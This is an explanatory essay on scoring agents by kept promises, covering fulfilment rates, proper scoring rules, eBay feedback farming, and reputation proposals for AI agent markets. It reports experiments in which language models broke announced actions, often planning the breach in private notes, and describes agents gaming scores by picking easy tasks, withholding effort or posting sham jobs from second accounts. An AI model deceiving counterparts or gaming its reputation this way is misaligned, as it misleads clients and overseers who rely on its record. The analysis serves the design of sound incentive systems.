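# Scoring AI agents on the promises they keep: difficulty weights, self-forecasts and assigned tasks

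## Promise scores and why easy promises raise them

A promise score is a number that measures how well an agent has kept its promises. The agent may be a person, a firm or an AI program that does work for users. A promise here is an agent's public statement that it will produce a checkable result by a set time, such as a mended roof by Friday or working software by noon. Other people and programs see which promises the agent kept and send more work to agents with high scores, so a high score is worth money to the agent.

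The idea of basing trust on promises predates AI agents. *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (2009) defines trust as the expectation that an agent will keep a promise, and reputation as the form that trust takes as it spreads through a network. These ideas matter more now that software agents hire one another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a proposed framework for handing tasks to AI agents, describes a tamper-proof ledger of completed tasks, with lighter oversight for agents with high reputations. It also warns that an agent could inflate its reputation by taking only simple, low-risk work. Under self-selection, where an agent chooses which tasks it promises and is scored on, any agent can raise its score by choosing easy ones.

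### Why a record of kept promises can sustain honesty

Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, model a firm that deals with a long series of customers, once each. In every period, the firm privately learns its costs, announces whether it will supply high or low quality, and then acts. The customer hears the announcement and sees whether the firm kept its word in each earlier period, but not what it had announced.

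In their worked example, costs are low half the time. When a trusting customer buys, high quality earns the firm 1 if costs are low and loses it 1 if they are high, while low quality earns 2 in either case. Low quality with no sale earns 0. So when costs are low, the firm can earn 2 by promising high quality and delivering low, compared with 1 for keeping its promise. When costs are high, it gains more from lying, because the same false promise still earns 2 while the best honest option, promising low quality and selling nothing, earns 0.

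For simplicity, suppose customers never return after seeing one broken promise. A firm that promises high quality only when its costs are low, and delivers it, earns an average of 0.5 per period. If it values each period at δ times the one before, cheating loses it 0.5δ/(1 − δ) in future trade and gains it 1 today when costs are low or 2 when they are high. The loss exceeds the smaller gain when δ is above 2/3 and the larger gain when δ is above 4/5, so a firm with δ above 4/5 does best to keep its word in every period.

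The theorem does not assume such unforgiving customers. Customers start out thinking that the firm might be an honest type, which chooses its announcements freely but carries them out whenever it can, or an opportunistic type, which says and does whatever suits it. If a customer hears a promise and does not act on it, that customer must think a breach fairly likely. If the firm delivers anyway, later customers have new evidence that it is honest, so this distrust fades as the firm keeps delivering. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a sufficiently patient firm earns, in every equilibrium, nearly as much as it would if it could bind itself in advance, and the result holds even when the record contains errors.

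It requires that the firm usually know, when it makes an announcement, what it will be able to do. There must also be some chance that the firm can't deliver high quality, and some chance that it can't deliver low quality (during an inspection, for example). Even an honest firm will then sometimes make each kind of announcement, so a promise of high quality isn't enough to show that a firm is dishonest.

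Without that condition, a firm can keep every promise and still be of no use to anyone. In the working-paper version of *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) construct an equilibrium in which the firm always promises low quality, always delivers it, and nobody buys. Customers would assume that a firm promising high quality was an opportunist bluffing, so no firm gains by promising it.

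Showing customers what the firm promised, as well as whether it delivered, can backfire. In an example from the 2022 article, customers see the whole history of announcements and actions. In one equilibrium, the opportunistic firm earns 1.75, but it would have earned more than 1.8 by binding itself. To look honest, it now also has to copy the honest type's choice of promises, which may suit it badly. This is one equilibrium of one example, so it hardly settles the case against disclosure, but it shows that a fuller record need not strengthen the incentive to build a reputation.

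The theory also assumes that the firm cannot escape its record. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) shows that reputation disciplines an agent less when the agent can easily drop its name and start again.

Language models often break promises when they have no reputation at stake. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put nine models into one-shot games in which each model had a publicly announced action and could then privately choose another. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6 percent of scenarios, though the experimenters had written the announcements for them. Repeated play leads only some models to keep their word more often. In a companion experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played ten rounds, making their own announcements and seeing everyone's past words and actions. In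 a game where diners split a restaurant bill equally, groups made up entirely of Claude Opus 4.6 agents broke their word every time in the first round, 6 percent of the time in the second, and 12 to 28 percent of the time after that. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke their word at least 90 percent of the time in all ten rounds.

### The fulfilment rate and tasks A, B and C

The simplest promise score is the fulfilment rate, the share of an agent's promises that it kept:

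fulfilment rate = promises kept ÷ promises made

An additive score instead sums credit over promises. A simple version adds one point for each kept promise and subtracts one for each broken one. Unlike the rate, it grows with the number of promises as well as with the agent's reliability.

Suppose an agent can promise one of three tasks each week. Task A is nearly certain to succeed but is worth little to the user. Task C has a 50% chance of success and is worth a great deal. Task B falls between them on both counts.

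| Task | Chance of success | Worth to the user if done | Expected worth | Promises kept out of 100 | Average points (+1 kept, −1 broken) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 | 98 | 0.96 |
| B | 0.80 | 5 | 4 | 80 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.50 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 0 |

An agent maximizing its score would promise A under either method. The user would much rather have C, which is worth about ten times as much on average even though it fails half the time. Over a hundred weeks, an agent that promises C delivers 1,000 units of value with a 50 percent record, compared with 98 units for an agent that promises A and has a 98 percent record.

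A larger penalty makes this worse. If a broken promise loses three points rather than one, A still earns 0.92 points on average, while B falls to 0.20 and C to −1. A user who responds to failures by raising the penalty therefore pushes agents further toward the task that matters least. The rate also recovers slowly after a failure. After a single broken promise of C, an agent needs about 32 promises of A to bring its expected rate back up to 95 percent.

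The rate can also rank agents in the wrong order. Imagine a weaker agent that succeeds at A 90 percent of the time and at C only 5 percent. If it promises A and the stronger agent promises C, the public record will show 90 percent for the weaker agent and 50 percent for the stronger one. A user who needs C done and hires by the record will pick the agent that will almost certainly fail. Some eBay sellers did something similar years ago, building up their feedback with one-cent sales.

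Builders have tracked a fulfilment rate since the late 1990s. In the Last Planner System, a construction planning method, teams commit to tasks for each planning period, typically a week, and track Percent Planned Complete, the share of those commitments they complete. The Lean Construction Institute recommends 75 to 90 percent, which task B would meet but task C would not. In *Aligning Near and Long Term Planning for LPS Implementations*, Emdanat and Azambuja (2016) draw on project records of between 2,000 and 60,000 activities to describe how a team can keep this figure high while its milestones slip, because it is finishing the wrong tasks. This can happen without anyone gaming the figure. In *THE NEW LPS® METRICS*, Christian and Pereira (2020) found from interviews and earlier papers that the most commonly cited problem with the system was the weak link between weekly promises and long-term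 milestones.

Both papers address this by separating required tasks from the rest. Emdanat and Azambuja count a task as required if, under the schedule, it must start within the planning period. They define Commitment Level as the share of required tasks that the team promised to do. Filling the week with easy extras therefore lowers a team's Commitment Level, even though its Percent Planned Complete does not drop.

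How often language models break their promises depends heavily on the task. In the ten-round games of Shi and colleagues, groups made up only of Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of their announcements in a game where the group's reward equals its lowest effort, but 61.9 percent in a game where one player must take a loss to spare the rest. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 percent across games. The rate also does not track the benefit to others. In the restaurant game, Llama broke 98.4 percent of its announcements and GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 percent. But the Llama agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which gave each of them an average payoff of 2.99. The GPT agents all ordered the expensive dish and got 2.00.

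### Scoring a promise as a forecast

A different approach has the agent attach a self-forecast to its promise, which is its estimate of the chance that it will succeed. For example, it might promise to do C and give itself a 50 percent chance. The user then needs a rule under which the agent does best by stating the true chance.

Weather forecasters met this problem first. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that forecasters judged by arbitrary scores were "playing the system", forecasting something other than what they thought would happen. He proposed a squared penalty. Write q for the stated probability and o for the outcome, with o = 1 if the agent keeps the promise and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is then (q − o)², and lower is better. (Brier himself added up the squares for rain and for no rain, so his version runs from 0 to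 2 rather than from 0 to 1.)

Suppose the true chance of success is p. With probability p the agent succeeds and its penalty is (1 − q)²; with probability 1 − p it fails and its penalty is q². On average the penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The agent controls only q, which appears only in the first term on the right. That term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the agent gets its best expected score by reporting its true probability. For task C, the average penalty is 0.25 if the agent reports the true probability of 0.5, and 0.41 if it overstates it as 0.9.

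If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and o, without squaring, the agent could score better by exaggerating. On task B, an honest forecast of 0.8 would receive an average penalty of 0.32, while a false claim of certainty would receive only 0.20.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened, which is ln q if it keeps the promise and ln(1 − q) if it breaks it. Higher is better. The average score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p, zero at p and negative above it. An honest forecast, q = p, therefore again gets the best average score. The log score penalizes overconfidence more than the Brier score does. An agent that claims certainty and fails gets minus infinity, while the worst possible Brier score is 1.

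Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a rule as proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. They credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the idea, in 1956. They also put a minus sign in front of the log score so that lower is better, while other sources omit it so that higher is better.

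The proof shows that honesty is the best answer to a fixed question, but it does not cover which question the agent should pick. The leftover term p(1 − p), the average penalty that even an honest agent receives, is 0.0196 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.25 for C. The log score ranks the tasks the same way, at about −0.10, −0.50 and −0.69. An honest agent that is free to choose therefore still promises A. Forecasting contests such as ForecastBench face the same difficulty when entrants answer different questions. The term is also symmetric, so a task with a 2 percent chance of success, honestly labelled, scores as well on average as A.

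Proper scoring also assumes that the forecaster cannot affect the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy stated this assumption openly. Most later work has kept it. Promises violate it because the agent is supposed to bring about the result it promises. Suppose the agent's chance of completing task C is 0.5 if it works and zero if it does not. If it works and honestly states 0.5, its average penalty is 0.25. If it states 0 and does nothing, its forecast is still honest and it gets a perfect score of 0.

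Research on forecasts that influence events supports the same conclusion. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating what they predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) finds that the best-scoring reports in this setting generally differ from what the expert believes, often by more than 5 to 10 percent in simulations. Both papers study the influence of the forecast itself. An agent that makes promises can also vary its effort, which gives it more room to influence the outcome.

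### Three faults and the proposed countermeasures

An agent capable of task C can let its user down in three ways. It can choose easy tasks, promising the easy task A week after week. It can misstate its chances, promising C with a stated probability of 0.9 to win the job when it knows the figure is 0.5. It can also withhold effort, taking on C with a low stated probability and then barely trying.

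A score can do well against one of these and badly against another. The Brier score penalizes the agent that claims 0.9 by an extra 0.16 per promise, while the fulfilment rate cannot penalize that claim because it records no probabilities. But the fulfilment rate is better at encouraging effort. Once an agent has promised C, failing would lower its fulfilment rate, so it has a reason to work, whereas the Brier score does not penalize a failure the agent predicted.

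Difficulty weights are meant to counter the choice of easy tasks by giving more credit for keeping harder promises. Difficulty is often estimated from how many other agents succeed at the same task. A similar method credits only the value that would not have come about anyway. *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026) has a related test of honesty, in which an honest agent's promise should not make the promised event less likely. Self-forecasts are meant to counter misstated chances of success. The agent attaches a probability to its promise, and that probability is scored with a proper scoring rule. With assigned tasks, the user or a third party decides what each agent will attempt. If the stronger and weaker agents described above are both given task C and try their best, their fulfilment rates come out near 50 and 5 percent, which ranks them correctly.

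## eBay sellers who built feedback on one-cent sales

An eBay seller who lists an item promises to send it, as described, to whoever pays. eBay's additive feedback score totals the outcomes of those promises. *The Actual Structure of eBay's Feedback Mechanism and Early Evidence* (Klein, Lambertz and colleagues, 2007) describes the rules of the time. After a sale, the buyer and seller could rate each other. A positive rating added one point, a negative rating subtracted one, and a neutral rating changed nothing. No trading partner could move a user's score by more than one point in total, however often they traded. eBay showed the score beside the user's name, and item pages also showed the seller's percentage of positive ratings. The price of the item affected neither number, so a one-cent sale counted as much as the sale of a car.

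### What a point cost

*Reputation in Online Auctions* (2006), by Jennifer Brown and John Morgan of the University of California, Berkeley, describes a busy trade in these points. According to a university release, *Some eBay Users Abuse Auction Site's Feedback System, Professor Finds* (2007), 526 sellers posted 6,526 listings for nearly worthless items between June and December 2005, apparently just to collect feedback, and 5,127 of the items sold. More than 80 percent of the listings had a fixed price of one cent. eBay charged 25 cents for a listing and 5 cents for the fixed-price option, so a seller lost 29 cents on each one-cent sale. Brown and Morgan bought a one-cent "Positive Feedback Ebook" from three sellers. It was a three-page file that advised readers to buy 100 nearly free items to reach a score of 100 within days.

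One seller, whom they call the landseller, posted 304 such offers in June 2005 and lost $87.64 on them. After his rating reached 598, with 100 percent positive feedback, he began offering parcels of undeveloped land in the southern United States, with opening bids from $2,200 to $6,000. He received no positive feedback for the land transactions. The lack of positive feedback does not prove he cheated the buyers, but they could not tell from his earlier record whether he could deliver a plot of land.

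The $87.64 comes to 28.8 cents for each of the 304 offers. That was also the price of a feedback point if every offer found a buyer who left a positive rating, but the real price was probably higher. About 79 percent of the listings in the whole market sold, and at that rate his offers would have earned him about 239 points at 37 cents each. Either way, a good part of his 598 points must have come from other trades. Even at 37 cents a point, a rating of 598 would cost about $220, a tenth of the lowest opening bid for the land.

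Buyers in this market got a better deal, because for one cent they got an e-book and could also receive a feedback point. eBay counted ratings from purchases and sales alike, so a person could start building a high score by buying these e-books before selling anything.

Many eBay sellers started out as buyers. In an article for New York University's Stern School of Business, the economists Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu describe the feedback histories of sellers in four markets. They counted a seller as having switched from buying to selling if more than half of the seller's first 20 comments were about purchases and more than 70 percent of the last 20 were about sales. By this test, 38 percent of Beanie Baby sellers had switched, as had 31 percent of sellers in each of two coin markets and 22 percent of laptop sellers.

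Buying first is not necessarily a sign of dishonesty. In Cabral and Hortaçsu's model in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2004), better sellers gain more from buying a reputation. The feedback data weakly support this, since a seller with one percentage point more negative ratings was 6.4 percent less likely to have switched from buying to selling. Cabral and Hortaçsu call their evidence of an economic motive weak, and some of these people may have been collectors who later became dealers.

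In the published version of their study, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010) found clearer signs of strategy at the end of sellers' careers. Sellers received more negative feedback just before they left eBay than over their careers as a whole. Those who plan to leave may be exploiting their reputations, though a run of bad luck could also lead to bad service, complaints and then an exit.

### Value imbalance in simulated markets

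Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, use the term "value imbalance" for the landseller's opportunity. A reputation system has this problem if it weights all reviews equally, whatever the sale was worth, because a seller can then deliver honestly on small sales and cheat on large ones. Software agents that sell services to one another can do the same.

Kerr and Cohen tested the value-imbalance attack in a simulated market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third used the attack. Every seller charged the same price for a given product, and a quarter of that price was profit. A cheat kept the whole price and sent nothing, so cheating on one $100 sale earned as much as delivering on four. Buyers discovered the fraud 14 days later and always reported it truthfully. The value-imbalance sellers tried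 to keep their ratio of honest to dishonest sales above a minimum so that their records stayed respectable.

The table gives the average cheat's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's for each of five published reputation systems. A figure above 100 means that cheats make more profit on average than honest sellers.

| System | How buyers judge a seller | Profit from random cheating | Profit from value imbalance |
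|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | Own experience only | 122 | 146 |
| Beta Reputation System | Everyone's counts of honest and dishonest sales | 63 | 126 |
| TRAVOS | Own experience if sufficient, otherwise others' reports | 58 | 225 |
| Yu and Singh | Similar, with an explicit measure of ignorance | 82 | 200 |
| Basic Trunits | Seller must hold enough trust units for the sale | 0 | 35 |

TRAVOS did well against random cheats and worst against value imbalance. Kerr and Cohen think it did worst there because a TRAVOS buyer with enough experience of a seller stops using other buyers' reports. A seller who has treated that buyer well on small sales can then cheat on a large one, even after other buyers have reported similar frauds.

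Basic Trunits, which Kerr and Cohen designed, held up because a seller must put up trust units in proportion to the price of each sale, and loses them by cheating. But the system gives new sellers some units for free. Sellers who opened an account, cheated, abandoned it and opened another earned 292 percent of the profit from selling honestly. All these percentages depend on invented market conditions, including a very high share of cheats, and on attack settings that Kerr and Cohen chose without tuning. They show that the attack can be profitable, but are little guide to how much it would earn on a real site.

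### Weighting feedback by price

The natural repair is to count each sale by its price:

value-weighted score = total price of promises kept − total price of promises broken

In a student project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, *eBay Reputation Extractor and Analysis Tools*, Beynon and Russo (2007) built feedback scores along these lines, based on the volume of each transaction. Suppose a seller delivers nine $1 items and then cheats on a $100 item. The seller has kept 90 percent of the promises by number of sales, but only about 8 percent by value ($9 out of $109). Price weights also remove the gain from splitting one job into many, provided the parts together cost no more than the whole.

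Weighting feedback by sale price would also have defeated the landseller's method. His 304 offers, at a penny each, would have earned him $3.04 of credit. To match a seller with $6,000 of good sales, he would have needed 600,000 penny sales, at a total loss of $174,000.

A seller with accomplices can build credit more cheaply. For example, the seller lists a $2,000 coin, and a friend buys it and leaves a glowing review. The seller sends nothing and quietly returns the money. If eBay takes a twentieth of the price, the pair lose $100 and the seller gains $2,000 of credit. Three such sales, to three friends or to three accounts the seller controls, produce $6,000 of credit for $300. The seller can then take $6,000 for a plot of land, never transfer the land, and come out $5,700 ahead. A dollar of credit costs 5 cents this way, compared with $29 through penny sales.

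A buyer and seller who fake a sale can raise its price and pay only a larger fee, and under price weights the higher price earns them more credit. Kerr and Cohen's simulation could not reveal this weakness because its buyers never lied. Price is also a poor measure of difficulty. Mailing a gold coin is about as easy as mailing a postcard, so a high value-weighted score may mean only that the seller deals in expensive things.

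### Reputation as a sum that a buyer can safely entrust

Price can instead be used to limit how much a buyer should risk. A seller who takes payment and sends nothing gains at most the price. Cheating therefore does not pay if

total price of the seller's open sales ≤ deposit forfeited + future profit lost

The last term is the one that sustains honesty in the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, but a marketplace cannot observe it. Swaminathan, Cattelan and colleagues (2008), in *Relating Reputation and Money in On-line Markets*, a Microsoft Research report, put in its place something that a marketplace can check, namely what the seller has already spent on trading there. They define a seller's sales limit as

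sales limit = verified costs of past good sales − prices of past bad sales + deposit

Verified costs include the marketplace's fees, plus insurance or shipping if the marketplace can confirm the payment. A sale is bad if it ends in fraud or in a complaint without a refund. Before bidding, a buyer sees the limit and the total price of everything the seller has on offer. If the total is below the limit, a seller who defrauded every buyer at once and vanished would still not recover what the reputation cost. The total covers all open sales because a cheat could otherwise stay under the limit with each buyer and defraud dozens before the first complaint.

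Swaminathan and colleagues exclude the price of a good sale from the limit because positive feedback is easy to fabricate. The next table compares the three scores, assuming every sale earns a positive rating from a different buyer and the seller has made no deposit.

| Past sales | Fees paid | Feedback score | Value-weighted score | Sales limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 penny sales | $91.20 | 304 | $3.04 | $91.20 |
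| 3 sham sales at $2,000 | $300 | 3 | $6,000 | $300 |
| 3 honest sales at $2,000 | $300 | 3 | $6,000 | $300 |

None of the three scores separates the sham sales from the honest ones, but the sales limit works without separating them. The accomplices have spent $300, so a buyer who respects the limit will trust them with at most that much. The landseller's 304 offers would have given him a limit of about $91. To sell his cheapest plot within the limit, he would have needed to deposit another $2,109 or pay the fees on about $42,000 of further sales.

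This protection is weaker than it sounds, because the seller cannot get the fees back by staying honest. A dealer who has paid $2,200 in fees over the years and plans to retire can take $2,200 for a last item, never send it, and keep the money. The fees are gone either way. The limit deters a stranger who would build a reputation only to cheat, and it gives an established seller something to lose if she wants to keep trading. Only the deposit deters a seller who is leaving anyway, and only the deposit can repay a buyer. If the price falls between the deposit and the limit, a buyer can still lose everything, although the cheat makes no overall profit.

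The scheme is also hard on newcomers, who must put down money before anyone can safely buy from them. To ease this burden, Swaminathan and colleagues suggest showing buyers the estimated risk of going over the limit. They collected about 10 million transactions from online marketplaces and computed limits from marketplace fees alone. The chance of negative feedback rose steeply once the value of a seller's goods on offer exceeded the limit by more than about $1,000. At around $30,000 over, it was more than ten times as high as below $1,000. But marketplaces do not publish confirmed frauds, so these figures measure buyer dissatisfaction. The data are also thin above $10,000.

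### What eBay changed

eBay went after the penny e-book directly. From 31 March 2008, its American site stopped sellers from auctioning or directly selling purely digital goods and offered them a classified ad at $9.95 for 30 days, according to HotHardware's *No More Auctions of Digital Goods on eBay* (2008). eBay explained, as Tom's Hardware reported, that sellers could list thousands of copies of the same file to manipulate their feedback. The British and Irish sites banned such goods in every format from 29 April. ChannelX's *Digital goods banned on eBay UK & Ireland* (2008) had little sympathy for the feedback sellers but noted that the ban also hit people with useful e-books to sell.

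Other changes that year made feedback easier to buy. Under eBay's *Upcoming Changes to Feedback* (2008), the same trading partner could add a point every week instead of only one ever. eBay wanted to reward sellers with repeat customers, but the change also let a single accomplice supply 52 points a year. eBay also cut its listing fees by 25 to 50 percent and raised its commission on completed sales, as ABC News reported in *Online auction listings down 13% in boycott of eBay*. The listing fee is nearly the whole cost of a penny sale, so these changes made penny sales cheaper, though high-priced sham sales now cost more.

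Dini and Spagnolo (2009), in *Buying reputation on eBay*, tested the new rules by trying to buy feedback, and found that they still could. They concluded that eBay had weakened its defences against bought feedback while strengthening them against retaliation, in which a seller answers a buyer's complaint with a negative rating. From May 2008, sellers could no longer leave buyers negative or neutral ratings. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard*, found that the marketplace's overall quality improved after that change.

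A marketplace can also keep its best measure of sellers private. Nosko and Tadelis built a measure of seller quality that eBay's users could not see, and showed its benefits in a controlled experiment that gave better sellers priority. Sellers can still try to guess what raises their score on such a measure, but they can't look up how much it would cost to gain a point.

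## Reputation scores in markets for AI agents

AI agents that sell services online, such as debugging a program or auditing a contract, now collect feedback from clients much as eBay sellers do. The clients may be people or other agents. In 2025 and 2026, developers and researchers proposed several ways to record this feedback. None of the four described here measures how hard each job was, so an agent can still build a reputation on easy jobs, much as an eBay seller could on one-cent sales.

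### What the records contain

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a proposed standard for Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that no single participant controls). It sets out three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a description of its services. The Reputation Registry handles feedback from clients, and the Validation Registry handles independent checks, such as rerunning the job.

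In a later draft from Ethereum, a client rates an agent from 0 to 100 and can add two tags. A built-in function returns the number of ratings and their average. If clients give 100 for a kept promise and 0 for a broken one, this average is the fulfilment rate, so an agent that takes on only task A from the first example scores about 98 and one that takes on task C scores about 50. The January 2026 version replaced the 0–100 score with a number that can be negative and have decimals. According to Ethernal, a site for blockchain developers, the same field can then hold a penalty or a response time.

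The standard has no field for task difficulty. A client could tag a job as hard, but tags are optional and clients can use them as they like. The standard leaves more elaborate scoring to outside services, which could add difficulty weights if they had a way to measure difficulty. Agents choose whether to accept the tasks clients offer, and only accepted tasks lead to feedback, so an agent can turn down every hard job without lowering its average.

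A forum post, *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, counts about 200,000 registered agents and 194,000 pieces of feedback, or less than one per agent. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that more active agents tended to have higher adjusted reputations between January and June 2026. Good reputations may have brought these agents work, or the agents may have built their reputations through the volume of their activity.

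*ERC-8183*, a proposal by Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), adds payment. The client locks the budget in escrow, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether the job is complete. If the job expires, the client gets the money back. The evaluator can attach a reason to the verdict, and a reputation system such as ERC-8004 can then use it. The client can name an agent or, as Ethernal notes, leave the job open for any agent to claim, which lets agents pick the easy jobs.

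The escrow shows each job's budget, so a reputation service could weight jobs by price. But the client may also act as evaluator. As in the sham coin sale, an agent's owner could post an expensive job from a second account, approve the result and get the budget back, paying only fees.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate record, or "card", for each type of task. Verifiers assess each job, and a success counts for more on its card if it is recent or passed a rigorous check. In the paper's example, agent α has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 percent success rate, and agent β has completed 50 with an 88 percent success rate. A client then needs a security audit of a contract that handles $10 million. A single overall score would favour α, even though β has the stronger record in security. Expert reviewers checked 30 of β's audits and passed 85 percent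 of them, while α has completed only 10 security tasks, all checked by automated scanners. AgentReputation would choose β or require a larger deposit from α.

This stops an agent from using easy debugging work to win audits. It does not stop an agent from bidding only on easy audits, because the strength of a check is different from the difficulty of the task. For example, an expert can spend a day confirming that a ten-line contract is safe. The proposal also ranks methods of checking but does not specify how many scanner results equal one expert review. Chishti and colleagues list this as an open problem and have not tested the system.

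Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, did run a market, though a simulated one. Each agent has a reputation for each type of task. After a job of quality y, from 0 to 1, the platform updates two running totals, r for good work and s for bad:

new r = λr + y

new s = λs + (1 − y)

reputation = (r + Wa) ÷ (r + s + W)

The factor λ is below 1, so old evidence fades. The term a is a community average that gives newcomers a starting reputation, and W is its weight. One set of runs used λ = 0.85 and W = 1. With those values and a = 0.5, an agent with a long perfect record has a reputation of 0.93. One complete failure cuts it to 0.80, and ten perfect jobs bring it back to 0.91. Fading makes the damage from failing a hard job less lasting, but it also lets an agent repair its record with ten easy jobs of the same type.

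Apart from some random noise, this market's platform ranks bids by reputation to the power 0.6, divided by price (as a share of the client's budget) to the power 0.4. An agent with a reputation of 0.5 must therefore charge 59 percent less than an agent with 0.9 to rank equally. But the agents with the best reputations did not always earn the most. Among eight language models and two simple bidding rules, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average reputation, 3.36 out of 5, and won 10.9 percent of the market. GPT-OSS-120B, at 3.34, won 15.0 percent, with winning bids averaging 55 percent of the budget. The bidding rule that targeted the highest budgets had a reputation of 3.33 and won 5.2 percent.

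| System | What goes into the record | Does difficulty count? | Who chooses the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | Client ratings and optional tags | No | Client offers, agent accepts |
| ERC-8183 | Verdict on each job, with its budget | No | Client names an agent, or any agent claims the job |
| AgentReputation | Success by task type, weighted by rigour of checking and by recency | Only through task type | Agents bid, platform selects |
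| Simulated labour market | Quality by task type, weighted by recency | Only through task type | Agents bid, platform matches |

The labour market also includes a small amount of assignment. An agent that trains instead of bidding takes a benchmark test in the type of task it trained for, and the result updates its public reputation. Part of its record therefore comes from tests rather than from jobs it chose to bid on.

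### Whether language models keep their announcements

A record can make agents more reliable only if they respond to it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, by Shi and colleagues, tested models in one-shot games, where no record carried over to later games. It used six games with three to five players and tested each model on every distinct combination of announcements. Each model was told to maximize its own outcome, and breaking an announcement carried no penalty.

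The restaurant game shows the temptation to break a promise. The expensive dish gives 10 units of enjoyment and costs 8, while the cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. If five diners split the bill, one who announces the cheap dish but orders the expensive one gains 5 in enjoyment and pays only 1.2 more. The other four pay the remaining 4.8 of the extra cost. If everyone does this, each diner's enjoyment minus cost is 2, instead of the 3 each would get if all ordered the cheap dish.

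The models broke 56.6 percent of their announcements on average. Qwen3-30B broke only 29.4 percent, while the other eight models broke between 54 and 68.2 percent. The models took 72.9 percent of the opportunities to gain by breaking an announcement without harming the group, but only 38.4 percent of those where their gain came at the group's expense. Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements and in most cases found little or no awareness of breaking a promise. The nine models may not have regarded the announcements as promises, since the experimenters had written them.

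*When Agents Lie* removes that doubt, because the agents in its ten-round games wrote their own announcements. Shi and colleagues ran the same six games with GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, then made its announcement and chose its action. Afterwards it gave each of the other agents a trust score from 1 to 5, and it saw these scores again when planning the next round. Each condition ran 20 times.

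The private plan shows whether a broken announcement was a planned lie or a change of mind. In the games where models broke nearly all their announcements, more than 90 percent of the breaches were already in the plan. In the volunteer's dilemma, where one player must bear a cost or everyone loses more, only 4.5 percent of GPT-5.2's breaches were planned. The plans are text the models wrote, so they may not show what drove the choice.

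Seeing the record led models to break fewer announcements in some games. When players could pay into a shared pool, GPT-5.2 and Claude broke 97 to 100 percent of their announcements at first and less than 10 percent by the end. But in the volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements rose from 10 percent to more than 33 percent, perhaps because it learned that others would volunteer.

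The restaurant game that mixed GPT-5.2 and Claude agents is the clearest evidence that a promise score can improve without anyone being better off. In the first round, about 90 percent of the agents' announcements were false, because they promised the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were all announcing the expensive dish and ordering it. Broken announcements fell to zero, so a fulfilment rate would have gone from very poor to perfect. Trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, yet every agent still earned 2.00. The agents had become honest by promising the worse outcome, like the firm in Fudenberg and colleagues' model that always promises low quality and delivers it.

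Shi and colleagues caution against treating these rates as estimates for deployed systems. The agents played for points over ten rounds and could not lose future customers, so the experiments provide little evidence of how agents would behave if they had a business to protect.

### When cashing in a reputation pays

Gatta and colleagues model an agent with a business to protect. Its reputation consists of an average score and the depth of the record behind that score, and both attract business. In each period the agent can work honestly for a fee or take what clients have entrusted to it. If it cheats, it loses its reputation and starts again, either under a new name or with a damaged record.

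The condition for honesty is simplest when reputation changes very slowly. Honest work then pays at least as well as cheating if

(f − aκ)v ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ (θ − κ)v − c + δN

Here v is the business entrusted to the agent in each period, f is its fee as a share of v, and θ is the share it could steal. As before, δ is the value of the next period relative to this one. Starting again costs the agent c, and its prospects afterwards are worth N. The deposit is a share κ of the business, and the agent forfeits the deposit if it cheats. The cost per period of tying up each unit of deposit is a. The left side is the value of staying honest for good, and the right side is the value of cheating now and starting again.

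In Gatta and colleagues' baseline, the fee is 6 percent, the agent could steal 70 percent, restarting costs 0.05, and a new agent gets 1 percent of the maximum business, which is 1. With no deposit and a δ of 0.9, honesty is worth 0.6v and cheating about 0.7v − 0.045. The agent therefore does best to stay honest while its business is below about 0.45 and to cheat once it grows beyond that, because a better reputation increases both what the agent has to lose and what it can steal. If δ is 0.95, honesty is worth 1.2v and the agent never gains by cheating.

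In the δ = 0.9 case, a deposit of just over 6 percent of the business keeps the agent honest even at the maximum, if tying up the money costs 1 percent per period. But deposits make honest work less profitable, and a deposit that cost more to hold than the agent earned in fees could make cheating more attractive. An agent about to leave the market has no future fees to lose, so its deposit would have to cover the whole gap between stealing and earning, which is 64 percent of the business.

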